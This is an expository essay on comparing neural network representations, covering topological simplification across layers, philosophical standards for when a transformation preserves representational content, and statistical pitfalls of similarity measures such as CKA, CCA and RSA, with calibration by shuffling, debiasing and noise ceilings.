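Networks that succeed at a task often destroy the topology of their inputs. Naitzat and colleagues trained networks to separate two tangled classes of points, such as nine pairs of interlocked rings. They trained at least 30 networks of each design until each network classified every training example correctly and misclassified only about 0.01 per cent of new ones. Then they computed the Betti numbers of one class after every layer. The class nearly always ended as a single piece without loops or voids, however complicated it was at first.

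The same thing happened in ten-layer networks trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from other digits, with each image reduced to 50 numbers. The table gives the sum of the Betti numbers for the zeros at a fine scale under three activation functions, the rules that turn a unit's input into its output.

| Activation function | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
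| Hyperbolic tangent | 525 | 408 | 266 | 145 | 30 | 9 |
| Leaky ReLU | 525 | 340 | 108 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 525 | 199 | 27 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so it can press a whole region of activation space onto a single point. The hyperbolic tangent squeezes numbers into the range from −1 to 1 but keeps different numbers different, so by itself it preserves topology. Naitzat and colleagues attribute its slower simplification to rounding, which turns values very close to 1 into exactly 1. (A layer with fewer inputs than the one before can merge points too, as when these networks went from 50 numbers to ten units.)

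Part of the drop also depends on the scale. At a coarser scale, the zeros have a total of 1 in the input and in every layer of the ReLU network, so there was nothing to simplify. The tangled shapes are better evidence because Naitzat and colleagues built them and knew their topology in advance.

If the last layer represents a digit as a zero, it does so after losing the topology that the zeros had in the input, so preserving content does not seem to require preserving topology. A defender of the topological grade can answer that the content has changed too. The input distinguishes slanted zeros from upright ones and thin zeros from thick ones, while the last layer only has to distinguish zeros from other digits. Its domain has two members, and two separate clusters match that domain perfectly.

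This answer is reasonable as long as the task fixes the domain in advance. If one can choose the domain after seeing the clusters, some domain will always fit.

For a task that needs the whole domain, the representation must preserve the domain's topology. Suppose activity varies continuously with heading, and later layers can recover every heading from it. Then no two headings share a pattern, and the patterns form a closed loop, because a continuous one-to-one image of a circle always has the circle's topology. If the loop breaks or crosses itself, either the activity jumps somewhere or two headings have become indistinguishable. A classifier that only separates north from south does not need to preserve this topology.

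Sufficiency is harder to defend, because the same mathematics applies to a network that has learned nothing. Photographs taken all the way round an object usually form a closed loop in the space of possible images, before any network processes them. A layer of hyperbolic tangent units with random weights, and at least as many units as the image has pixels, will almost certainly give different images different activations, and so preserve the loop. A loop in a trained layer is therefore weak evidence that training produced it, unless the loop was absent or less regular before training.

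## Which transformations should leave content unchanged?

Swapping two units of a layer changes almost every activity pattern, but few people would say it changes what the layer represents. Stretching one axis or smoothly bending the whole activation space is more controversial. Philosophers and scientists have defended five standards for deciding such cases. Content might survive a transformation that preserves distances, the relations the system uses, what a readout can recover, or what the network computes. It might also survive any change that resembles the ordinary differences between individuals of the same kind.

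### Keeping the distances

The philosopher Paul Churchland holds that a state's content depends on its position relative to other states in activation space. *Empiricism and State Space Semantics* (2012) calls this theory neurally reductionist, and also holistic because each content depends on the others. In 1992 Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that positions in two people's spaces are comparable only if the axes mean the same in both, which presupposes the sameness of meaning that the theory was supposed to explain.

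Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, propose that points in two spaces represent the same thing when they stand in the same distance relations, even if the spaces' axes don't match. They measure the Euclidean distance between every pair of patterns in each network and correlate the two lists of distances, an early form of Pearson RSA. Shifts, rotations, reflections and changes of scale therefore leave content unchanged.

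To test this, they trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the samples in four encodings, meant to resemble the sense organs of four species. Three encoded the intensity of light at 12 wavelengths, as decimals, as binary digits or as bumps of activity spread over several units. The fourth numbered the samples in order. The distances in the hidden layers always correlated above 0.87 among networks with the same encoding, and above 0.8 between the three intensity encodings. A second experiment varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10. Networks with one or two units failed to learn, but the distances in larger networks with the same encoding still correlated at 0.93 on average. The hidden distances correlated with the input distances at only 0.23 for the intensities and 0.33 for the sample numbers, so the networks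 had not simply copied their inputs.

Churchland called this work "a decisive answer" to Fodor and Lepore. It is less decisive for networks with different input encodings than for networks that share one. The inputs in the three intensity encodings already correlated at about 0.6 or more. Only the numbered samples were markedly different, and in the second experiment the hidden layers trained on them correlated at only about 0.3 with those trained on intensities. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this to shorter training. But if distances fix content, the two groups of networks had largely different colour contents even though they learned the same five labels.

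Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that Churchland had confused two sorts of space. In his illustration of face perception, each axis stands for a property of faces, such as nose width, whereas each axis of an activation space stands for a neuron. Matching two activation spaces therefore matches brain states, and it takes a further argument to show that the matched states share their content.

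In their counterexample, two people place rocks identically on the hard–soft, black–white and heavy–light axes. One of them also has an axis for animacy, and thinks that rocks are livelier than turtles. The smaller space fits inside the larger one, but the two people hardly share a concept of rocks. This is evidence against Churchland's suggestion that spaces of different sizes can be compared through a common subspace. It is a weaker objection to correlating distances across the whole space, because the animacy axis moves rocks closer to animals and so changes those distances.

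The demand for a further argument is harder to meet, because a ring of hues and a ring of headings can have identical distances, so distances alone cannot establish what a layer is about. Laakso and Cottrell in effect settle this in advance by labelling each pattern with the stimulus that evoked it. Similarly, on O'Brien's account, a system's behavioural dispositions tie its vehicles to a domain, and resemblance then determines which vehicle represents which member of that domain. Although distances never fix content by themselves, they could still determine whether a transformation changes it.

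It remains unclear why plain distance, rather than ranks or a weighted distance, should decide which transformations leave content unchanged. Fodor and Lepore imagine two people who disagree about whether being well read matters more for philosophers or for engineers, and ask how similar their concepts of the two professions are. Giving a property more weight amounts to stretching its axis. The correlation of distances measures the effect of the stretch but doesn't explain why the stretch should matter.

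### Keeping the relations that the system uses

The philosopher Nicholas Shea, whose account Williams draws on, makes content depend on use. A relation among vehicles helps fix content if it is an exploited relation, meaning that later processing is systematically sensitive to it and its match with a relation in the world helps explain the system's success at a task. A transformation that preserves the exploited relations leaves content unchanged, even if it changes other relations. For example, someone who measures a map with a ruler would notice if it were stretched, but someone who only checks which station comes next would not.

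Place cells are Shea's main example. While a rat rests, its place cells can fire in sequences, each cell exciting the cells for neighbouring places. In some models the rat then takes the route whose sequence reaches the goal soonest. Co-activation is an exploited relation because it matches the nearness of places, but the cells' positions in the hippocampus are not exploited, because nothing downstream responds to them. A rat that always follows the fastest sequence needs only the order of the route lengths. Its sequences could slow down unevenly, as long as the shortest route's sequence still finished first.

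O'Brien's thermostat can show how the required grade of resemblance depends on what uses the vehicle. Its strip bends further as the room cools. Suppose an even strip bends 1 mm for every degree below 20 °C, while an uneven strip's bend grows with the square of that shortfall. Also suppose a heater supplies half a kilowatt per millimetre of bend.

| Room temperature | 20 °C | 18 °C | 16 °C | 14 °C |
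|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even strip, bend | 0 mm | 2 mm | 4 mm | 6 mm |
| Uneven strip, bend | 0 mm | 1 mm | 4 mm | 9 mm |
| Heater with the even strip | 0 kW | 1 kW | 2 kW | 3 kW |
| Heater with the uneven strip | 0 kW | 0.5 kW | 2 kW | 4.5 kW |

A simple switch works equally well with either strip. If its contact sits at 2 mm for the even strip, or at 1 mm for the uneven one, it lights the furnace whenever the room falls below 18 °C. This only requires that colder rooms bend the strip more, so a topological match is enough, provided that it pairs the cold end of the temperature range with the most bent position of the strip. Maley requires similarly little in simple cases in *Structural and Analog Representation*. A thermometer counts as an analog representation because its liquid rises with the temperature, and Maley argues that analog and structural representation are the same thing.

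The heater also needs equal steps of temperature to produce equal steps of bend, which is a metric match. Its output is proportional to the shortfall in temperature with the even strip, but with the uneven strip it supplies half the heat the room needs at 18 °C and one and a half times what the room needs at 14 °C, as if the room were at 11 °C.

Other devices need the ordinal grade. Suppose three rooms in a row are at 20, 16 and 14 °C, each with its own strip, and a fan can mix the air across only one of the two walls between them. The fan should mix air across the wall with the larger temperature difference, so only the rank order of the differences matters. Even strips differ by 4 mm across the first wall and 2 mm across the second, so the fan correctly mixes air across the first, but uneven strips differ by 4 mm and 5 mm, so it wrongly mixes air across the second.

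These contrasts go beyond O'Brien, who requires only that curvature correspond to temperature "in an orderly fashion". If one strip drives both a switch and a heater, replacing the even strip with the uneven one seems to change its content for the heater but not for the switch. A defender of this standard can accept that result because, on O'Brien's view, a vehicle represents something only for a user, and two users may need different things from the same vehicle.

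A more serious difficulty is that many users never compare vehicles. The switch and the heater respond to one curvature at a time. A honeybee that follows a dance to find nectar does not compare it with other dances, although the dances vary systematically with the directions they indicate. Shea (2023), in *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, calls such families of vehicles organised, because similar vehicles carry similar contents, and distinguishes them from structural representations. A layer in a simple network is like the strip, since the next layer processes each pattern separately and never measures the distance between two patterns. Artiga (2023), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, doubts more generally that structural representation can play the theoretical role recent work assigns it.

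When choosing transformations, how the system behaves matters more than whether we call the correspondence structural. The uneven strip makes the heater respond wrongly in either case. Some parts of networks do compare patterns. Attention in language models, for example, takes dot products between transformed patterns for different words. In practice, the main obstacle is that researchers who compare two layers seldom know which relations the later layers are sensitive to.

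### Keeping what a readout can recover

One way around this obstacle is to consider every possible user of one type, such as every linear readout. A linear readout is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, fitted to predict some property of the items. Each unit in the next layer usually starts by computing a weighted sum of the same activations, so linear readouts are a natural measure of what later processing could get from the layer in one step. By this standard, a transformation leaves content unchanged if linear readouts can recover the same properties before and after it.

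Which transformations count as leaving content unchanged depends on whether large readout weights have drawbacks. If an axis shrinks to a third of its length, a readout can compensate by tripling its weight on that axis. In a noisy system, this also triples any noise that the axis carries.

To make this precise, let **X** hold the centred patterns, one per row, and let **z** list the values to recover. Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus a penalty, κ times the sum of the squared weights. Its predictions are

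**ẑ** = **X**(**X**ᵀ**X** + κ**I**)⁻¹**X**ᵀ**z**.

When κ is 0, the weights are not penalized, so replacing **X** with **XA**, for any invertible **A**, leaves the predictions unchanged because the readout can multiply its weights by **A**⁻¹. As κ grows, the predictions shrink and become proportional to **XX**ᵀ**z**. A rotation leaves this product unchanged, but stretching one axis generally changes it.

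*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey et al., 2024) uses this reasoning to reinterpret familiar similarity measures. Suppose we fit a readout from each of two layers to the same target and take the dot product of their predictions. We average this over random targets whose values are independent across items and have equal variance, then divide by the geometric mean of the same average computed for each layer paired with itself. The result is mean squared CCA if the weights are unpenalized and the layers have equal width, and linear CKA if large weights are very heavily penalized.

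With free weights, the similarity between the three items at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2) and their threefold horizontal stretch is 1, the CCA score. It falls to 0.93 when κ is 1 and approaches the CKA score of 0.75 as κ grows.

A small Procrustes distance also guarantees that penalised readouts from the two layers will behave alike. If a rotation brings **X** within a distance *d* of **Y**, and the squared entries of each matrix sum to 1, the predictions **XX**ᵀ**z** and **YY**ᵀ**z** differ by at most 2*d* in root mean square. This bound follows from writing **XX**ᵀ − **YY**ᵀ as (**X** − **Y**)**X**ᵀ + **Y**(**X** − **Y**)ᵀ after the rotation.

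Averaging over targets is open to objection because it gives an arbitrary labelling of four historical events as much influence as their dates, although no sensible user would want the labelling. Harvey and colleagues suggest exploring other assumptions about the targets, and a researcher who knows the task could give its targets more weight.

The choice of permitted readouts is harder to justify, since it determines the answer. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines similarity without any such restriction. Two representations Z₁ and Z₂ of an input X count as similar when

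I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0,

which means that anyone who knows one of them learns nothing more about the input from the other. By this standard, every one-to-one map preserves content, even one that scatters neighbouring items at random. An untrained layer that keeps all its inputs distinct would have the same content as a trained layer that does so. Defenders of linear readouts can reply that their restriction reflects what the next layer is able to compute. But that invites the question of what the next layer actually does compute.

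### Keeping what the network computes

The argument for CCA's broad invariance also applies to content. If we insert an invertible matrix **A** after a layer and its inverse into the next weights, everything the network computes afterwards stays the same. If we ascribe content to explain what a network does, it is hard to see how this could change its content.

This argument is a problem for distance in particular. In the example of the three items, stretching the horizontal axis by three changes the first item's nearest neighbour from the second item to the third, but dividing the matching weights by three keeps the output the same. So even neighbourhood structure, which depends only on ranks, can change without changing the network's behaviour. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) makes a similar point about learned codes for categories, but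 concentrates on rotations and reflections because its mathematics relies on quantities that these preserve.

Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch applied the argument to language models. The last layer turns a text x into a vector λ(x), and each possible next word y has a vector γ(y). The model's probability for y is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). Multiplying every γ by **A** and every λ by the inverse transpose of **A** leaves these probabilities unchanged. But it changes the dot products between the γ vectors, so the model's predictions do not determine how far apart two words are.

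They restore a definite geometry by adding a requirement, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) explains. Concepts that can vary independently, such as whether a word is English or French and whether it refers to a man or a woman, must be perpendicular. One product that they propose for this purpose is

⟨**u**, **v**⟩ = **u**ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹**v**,

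where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors across the whole vocabulary. If **A** multiplies every vector, its effects on the vectors and on the covariance cancel, as they do in the Mahalanobis distance. Distance is partly conventional on this view, because the predictions fix it only after someone has stipulated which concepts should be perpendicular.

Real networks have less freedom than this suggests. Inserting a matrix adds a stage to the network. If the architecture must stay the same, the existing weights on either side of the layer have to absorb the change, and the operations around them determine which changes they can absorb.

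| Position of the layer | Changes that the surrounding weights can generally absorb |
|---|---|
| Between two linear stages | Any invertible linear map |
| After ReLU | Reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number |
| After the hyperbolic tangent | Reordering the units and reversing their signs |
| Before root-mean-square normalisation | Rotations, reflections and one common change of scale |

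Tripling the weights into a ReLU unit triples its activation, and dividing its outgoing weights by three cancels the change. A rotation would usually make some activations negative, which ReLU cannot produce. Many language models use root-mean-square normalisation, which divides each pattern by a measure of its length. Rotations preserve that length, but stretching one axis changes it by different amounts for different patterns.

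A ReLU layer thus allows stretches along its axes but not rotations, while a normalised layer allows rotations but not stretches. No single invariance therefore suits every layer, even if the only requirement is to preserve the network's function. Training restricts the allowed transformations further because, as Kornblith and colleagues point out, stretching a network's inputs changes how it learns from them.

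A state's function also depends on more than the layer being compared. Fodor and Lepore imagine a group of neurons with a state that triggers flight, then place the group in a larger brain without changing the connections among those neurons. The same state may no longer trigger anything. If content depends on function, comparing two activation spaces in isolation cannot establish that they share content.

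To preserve a role for distance, one can define it by its effects, so that two patterns are close if replacing one with the other barely changes the output. Distances defined this way stay the same under any change that the later weights compensate for. The argument from function then implies that only distances measured along the units' own axes are conventional.

### When individual units matter

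When we compare layers using a measure that ignores rotation, we assume that it does not matter how a layer divides its activity among its units. But it does matter to a downstream component that is connected to only some of them. Although a rotation preserves all distances in the full space, those few units may carry much less of the information afterward.

*Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) measures how much a layer's geometry depends on having all of its units. The method randomly splits the units into halves, builds a dissimilarity matrix of cosine distances from each half, and computes the rank correlation between the two matrices. It then averages this correlation over many splits, 30 by default. A value near 1 means either half is enough to recover the arrangement of the items. Rotating one representation so that its axes became its principal components reduced this value from 0.903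 to almost zero, while linear CKA between the original and the rotated version remained at 1.000.

This shows that rotations can matter to users with limited connections, but not that they change content for everyone. The stability measure also does not track usefulness in any simple way. Among 170 vision models, DINOv2 transferred well to new tasks but ranked in the bottom quarter for stability on five of six data sets. But when readouts were fitted to random subsets of units, and Raju controlled for how well the features suited the task, more stable layers gave less variable results on five of the six data sets.

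### Keeping what members of a kind share

The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins proposed basing the permitted transformations on how individual animals differ. No two mice have the same neurons, yet the same brain area presumably does much the same job in each. A comparison should therefore ignore whatever transformations are needed to map one mouse's responses onto another's. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, define the inter-animal transform class as the smallest set of functions that maps responses between members of a population as accurately as possible. They want to find out which models share the brain's mechanisms, so using the class to settle questions of content requires the further assumption that members of the population represent the same things.

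A class can be too strict to match two animals or so loose that it matches everything. Thobani and colleagues therefore also test whether each candidate keeps different brain areas apart. For each area in each animal, they calculate

(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average dissimilarity to the same area in other animals and b is the average dissimilarity to other areas. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, for example, the result is 0.75.

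They began with artificial networks that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training images. Each unit in these networks passes its summed input z through the softplus function, ln(1 + eᶻ), a smooth approximation of ReLU. At every layer, the summed inputs in one network were close to a linear transformation of those in any other. The activations matched less closely after softplus, but the match returned in the summed inputs to the next layer.

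This pattern suggested a mapping that undoes softplus in one network, applies a linear map and then applies softplus again. It predicted the other network's activations substantially better than ordinary linear regression. A seven-layer network trained on a million patterns could learn far more complicated mappings, but it was not much more accurate and distinguished the layers less well. Matching individual units was less accurate than linear regression and also worse at distinguishing the layers.

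The successful mapping is linear in the inputs but warps the activations. Suppose a unit has activations of 0.31, 0.69 and 1.31 for inputs of −1, 0 and 1. Doubling the inputs lowers the first activation to 0.13, leaves the second at 0.69 and raises the third to 2.13.

Results from real brains were similar but less clear. In recordings from 31 mice that viewed 118 stimuli, an approximate version of this mapping again predicted responses better than linear regression. In brain scans of people who viewed 1,000 images, linear regression did best, perhaps because the scans were too coarse to reveal the effect of individual neurons' nonlinearities.

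The direction of a mapping also matters. Linear maps from several vision models to human brain scans hardly distinguished the models, but maps from the brain to each model separated them strongly. Mapping only from the model to the brain can miss features that the model has and the brain lacks. Sameness of content should presumably be symmetric.

The approach risks circularity when the question is about content, because a method that disregards differences between animals will also disregard any difference in how they represent the world. The choice of population therefore matters. A class of transformations based on both colour-blind people and people with full colour vision might hide a difference in what they represent. Requiring different brain areas to stay distinct gives some protection, because a class that ignored every difference would fail this test. But a class could pass and still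 ignore a subtler difference in content.

The true class of transformations may be narrower than any that Thobani and colleagues tested. They cite evidence that units in separately trained networks respond to similar things, and that the same is probably true of neurons in different brains. They suspect that the correct mappings combine units only within limited groups.

### One stretched axis and one smooth warp

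The five standards disagree even about simple cases. In the table below, the stretch triples the distances between the three items, and the warp moves the four events from years 0, 1, 3 and 7 to positions 0, 6, 9 and 10.

| What has to survive | Stretched axis | Smooth warp |
|---|---|---|
| Distances | Content changes; distances correlate at 0.04 | Content changes; distances correlate at 0.26 |
| Exploited relations | Changes for a user that picks nearest neighbours, but not for one that ranks items along a single axis | Changes for a user of intervals, but not for one that only needs to know which event came first |
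| What linear readouts recover | Unchanged if weights are free, changed if large weights are costly | Changes; the best linear readout accounts for 67 per cent of the variance in the dates |
| What the network computes | Unchanged in a ReLU layer if the weights compensate; the weights cannot compensate before normalisation | Changes, unless the network gains a nonlinear stage that undoes the warp |
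| Differences between individuals | Unchanged if individuals differ by arbitrary linear maps | Unchanged only if individuals of the same kind differ by warps of this form |

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what uses the layer. A nearest-neighbour classifier depends on distances, while a user that can choose its weights freely depends on linear recoverability. Shea's standard is based on the actual user, so it should take precedence when that user is known. The other standards are best treated as informed guesses about unidentified users. The comparison between individuals has the advantage of being based on data, but the data are about mechanisms and only indirectly about content.

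A trained network's later weights are fixed, so even swapping two units would disrupt its output, although nobody thinks the swap changes content. A fairer test of the warp would apply it to a layer and then let the next weights adjust only by a rotation. If performance recovered, the later layers could not have depended on the distances that the warp changed.

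## How much of a similarity score is chance, noise or choice of measure?

The transformations a similarity measure ignores determine what it compares, but knowing them isn't enough to interpret a score. A linear CKA of 0.5 can come from two layers with a lot in common or from two tables of random numbers. To interpret the score, a researcher also needs to know what score unrelated systems would get, how much noise has lowered the score, and which differences barely affect it.

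### What unrelated layers score

Suppose two layers respond to the same n items, but their activations are unrelated. The covariance between a unit in one layer and a unit in the other is then zero on average, but in any finite sample it lies slightly above or below zero. CKA squares these covariances before summing them, so the errors accumulate instead of cancelling.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, calculate how large the total becomes. Assume that the units within each layer are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. The squared sample covariance of an unrelated pair of units is then 1/(n − 1) on average. With d₁ units in one layer and d₂ in the other there are d₁d₂ pairs, so the expected cross-covariance energy, the sum of all the squared covariances, is

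E‖**C**‖² = d₁d₂/(n − 1).

With 512 units in each layer and 1,024 items, this comes to 512²/1,023, or about 256.

CKA divides this energy by the value each layer gives when compared with itself. In the example, that value is about 769, of which 513 comes from units paired with themselves and 256 from chance covariances between different units. Two unrelated layers therefore have a CKA of about 256/769, or 0.33. An approximation quoted by Murphy and colleagues gives the same result. For n items and two layers of d units each, it reduces to d/(n + d + 1), which is close to d/n when there are many more items than units and approaches 1 when there are many more units than items. With 4,096 units and the same 1,024 items, the chance level is 0.80.

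Real layers usually have a lower chance level, because a few directions hold most of their variance. The effective number of dimensions can be measured by the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. It equals d when all components have the same variance and approaches 1 when one component dominates. The calculation above is still approximately correct with the participation ratio in place of d.

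The overlap of nearest neighbours has a much lower chance level. If two systems are unrelated, each of an item's k nearest neighbours in one has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among its k nearest neighbours in the other, so the expected overlap is k/(n − 1). With 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, that is about 0.01, however many units the layers have. The expected overlap of spanning trees is 2/n, by a similar argument.

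| Measure | Expected score for unrelated layers | With 1,024 items and 512 units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with a correlation as comparator | About 0 | About 0 |
| Linear CKA | d/(n + d + 1) | 0.33 |
| CCA, mean squared | d/(n − 1), if d is less than n | 0.50 |
| Mutual k-nearest neighbours, k = 10 | k/(n − 1) | 0.01 |
| Spanning-tree overlap | 2/n | 0.002 |
| Triplet and quadruplet indices | 1/2 without ties | 0.50 |

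A score of 0.4 would be forty times the chance level for shared neighbours, slightly above chance for CKA, and below chance for CCA.

Width also inflates the CKA of related layers. Suppose each unit in one layer correlates at 0.5 with its counterpart in the other and with nothing else. With unlimited items, their CKA would be 0.25. With 4,096 units and 1,024 items, it is about 0.85, hardly more than the 0.80 of unrelated layers. Rescaling the scores so that 0.80 becomes 0 and 1 stays at 1 gives 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, the true value.

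### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers who compare whole networks seldom know which layers correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. For networks of 24 and 32 layers, this is the highest of 768 scores.

The highest of many chance scores is usually well above their average. If the scores of unrelated pairs were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 4 would lie about one standard deviation above the mean, and the highest of 768 about three. Scores of neighbouring layers are not independent, which weakens the effect. Gröger and colleagues prove an upper limit that does not require independence. If the scores have mean μ and their upper tails fall off at least as fast as those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected maximum of M scores is at most μ + Cσ√(log M), where C is a constant.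 In their simulations with random layers, the highest CKA rose as the number of layers per network increased from 2 to 128.

Deeper networks can look more alike merely because they have more layers to search. They also tend to be wider, which raises the similarity score expected by chance for every pair of layers compared.

### Calibration by shuffling

One can estimate the chance level of almost any measure by destroying the pairing between the two systems and computing the score again. Gröger and colleagues turn this into a general procedure:

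1. Compute the score s with the items correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of one activity matrix, so that each item's pattern in one system goes with a random item's pattern in the other, and recompute the score. Repeat this K times. They recommend at least 200.
3. Sort all K + 1 scores, including the original, from lowest to highest. The critical value τ is the one at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up. With 200 shuffles and α = 0.05, it is the 191st of 201.
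4. Set the calibrated score to (s − τ)/(s_max − τ), where s_max is the highest possible score, or to 0 if s is below τ.

The p-value is the fraction of the K + 1 scores, including s itself, that are at least as high as s. If the two systems are unrelated and the items are interchangeable, the calibrated score exceeds zero at most 5 per cent of the time, regardless of layer width or how activations are distributed.

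When the reported number is the best of many layer pairs, step 2 has to repeat the whole search. Each repeat applies the same shuffle to every layer and takes the maximum over all pairs as one shuffled score. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum is not enough, because about 38 of 768 independent, unrelated pairs would pass a 5 per cent threshold by chance.

The four events can be paired in only 24 ways, so every pairing can be scored. Linear CKA between the arrangements 0, 1, 3, 7 and 0, 6, 9, 10 is 0.67. The average over all 24 pairings is 0.33, and four pairings score 0.67 or more, so p is 4/24, or 0.17. One wrong pairing scores 0.998, because the second arrangement read backwards closely resembles the first. The critical value is the second-highest of the 24 scores, 0.95. The correct pairing scores less than this, so its calibrated score is 0. When the second arrangement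 is 0, 2, 5, 11 instead, the correct pairing has the highest score, 0.998. The critical value is then 0.91, the calibrated score is 0.98, and p is 1/24, or 0.04.

The guarantee fails when items come in clusters. Suppose the items are 1,000 frames from ten video clips, and two systems agree only about which frames belong to the same clip. A free shuffle breaks up the clips, so it treats the frames as 1,000 independent pieces of evidence when there are closer to ten. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that preserve the grouping, such as exchanging whole clips or shuffling frames only within a clip. These test different things, and shuffling within clips tests whether the systems agree about anything finer than clip membership.

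Calibration does not supply a true scale of similarity either. The top of the scale is a perfect score, which means something different for each measure, so a calibrated CKA of 0.3 and a calibrated neighbour overlap of 0.3 are not equal amounts of resemblance. The zero point also moves with α. Calibration does make scores of the same measure more comparable across networks of different sizes, which is why it could weaken the evidence from CKA that networks converge as they grow.

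### Debiased CKA

The inflation of CKA comes mostly from the diagonals of the two similarity matrices. Each diagonal entry is the dot product of a pattern with itself, which is always positive and grows with the number of units, so the diagonals match whether or not the systems are related. Debiased CKA sets them to zero. If **K** and **L** are the two matrices after this step, it replaces each sum of products in the ordinary formula by

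[tr(**KL**) + (ΣK)(ΣL)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2Σ(**KL**)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)),

where Σ adds up all the entries of a matrix. The second and third terms take over the job of centring. The resulting score is close to zero on average for unrelated data and can be negative.

The problem is especially serious with brain recordings, which usually contain many more measurements per image than images. Murphy and colleagues compared a random matrix of 1,024 items and 1,024 units with others that had between 10 and 250,000 units. Under the approximation they quote, the chance level of ordinary CKA rises from 0.07 with 10 units to 0.71 with 250,000. Debiased CKA stayed near zero throughout. They then compared two image-recognition networks with brain activity recorded while people viewed the same pictures. Ordinary CKA was high even when random numbers replaced the brain data, and shuffling the real data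 barely changed it. Debiased CKA was zero in both controls. With the correct pairing, it was slightly positive for functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, but still showed no similarity for magnetoencephalography, which records magnetic fields outside the head.

Debiasing is quicker than shuffling, and in simulations by Gröger and colleagues the two corrections gave nearly the same CKA. But debiasing works only for CKA, does not correct for a search over layers, and corrects only the average. For example, debiased CKA between 0, 1, 3, 7 and 0, 6, 9, 10 is 0.998, although its average over all 24 pairings is exactly zero. Four of those pairings give 0.998, so p is again 0.17. With few items, even an unbiased score needs a significance test.

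### Noise and the noise ceiling

Noise can also lower scores. In RSA on brain data, even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1 with a person's dissimilarity matrix, because it cannot predict the noise. Correlations of 0.1 or 0.2 are common and do not necessarily mean that a model has failed. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the score that a perfect model would get.

Suppose each person's dissimilarities are a common pattern plus independent noise, and any two people's matrices correlate at 0.09. A model that matched the common pattern exactly would correlate with each person's matrix at √0.09, or 0.3, which is the ceiling for any model. A model that correlates at 0.24 is at 80 per cent of that ceiling. It accounts for only 6 per cent of the variance in one person's dissimilarities, but for 64 per cent of the variance that any model could explain (0.24²/0.3²).

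Researchers don't know the common pattern, so they estimate lower and upper bounds for the noise ceiling, as Nili and colleagues did in their RSA toolbox. Correlating each person's matrix with the average of everyone else's gives a lower bound, because that average still contains noise. Including the person in the average gives an upper bound, because the person's own noise is then in both matrices. With 12 people in the example, the bounds are 0.22 and 0.41, so a report might say that a model scoring 0.24 had reached the ceiling. With 100 people, the bounds narrow to 0.29 and 0.31, and the same model falls short. Reaching the noise ceiling can mean that the model is good or that the data are too poor to show what is wrong with it.

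The ceiling also falls when people really differ from one another, because those differences count as noise, and it rises with any artefact that all participants share. It therefore measures how reproducible the dissimilarities are, not whether they reflect anything the brain represents.

Most artificial networks have no noise of this kind, but they can contain activity that is irrelevant to the task, which has a similar effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows how far such activity can lower CKA. When strong random activity is added to a copy of a layer, spread over many extra units, it pushes all items about equally far apart. CKA between the layer and its noisy copy then falls towards √(k/n), where k is the layer's effective number of dimensions. With 4 dimensions and 10,000 items, this is 0.02. The four events changed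 in the same way, but less, when each received its own axis, and their CKA fell to 0.60, close to the limit of √(1/3), or 0.58.

### Structure inherited from the inputs

Two systems can also score well above chance because they received the same inputs. Two photographs of blue sky have similar pixels, so almost any network, trained or not, will give them similar patterns in its first layers.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, used 20 small photographs to measure CKA in the first layer of image-recognition networks. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to the weights of a trained one. CKA was 0.99 between the two random networks, but only 0.95 between the trained network and a version trained further on similar pictures.

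They correct for this by computing a similarity matrix **K**₀ from the raw inputs and subtracting the best-fitting multiple of **K**₀ from each layer's matrix **K**. The similarity between the remainders was 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the trained ones. In a larger test, they asked whether 50 networks trained on one set of pictures were more similar to a network trained on another set than random networks were to each other. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, all 50 passed this test with corrected CKA. With ordinary CKA, none passed against one kind of random network and 28 per cent passed against another. In the last four blocks, almost none passed with either version.

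Calibrating a score against shuffled data does not remove similarity that comes from shared inputs, because shuffling breaks the link to those inputs, so the shuffled baseline does not include it. Gröger and colleagues found a calibrated CKA of zero when unrelated random networks processed the same inputs, but those inputs were Gaussian noise. The score was probably zero because noise in many dimensions has few clusters or near-duplicates for a network to preserve.

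Subtracting the input structure is appropriate for finding out what training has added. But if the question is whether a layer preserves the similarities among colours, and the inputs already contain those similarities, subtraction would remove part of the resemblance under study.

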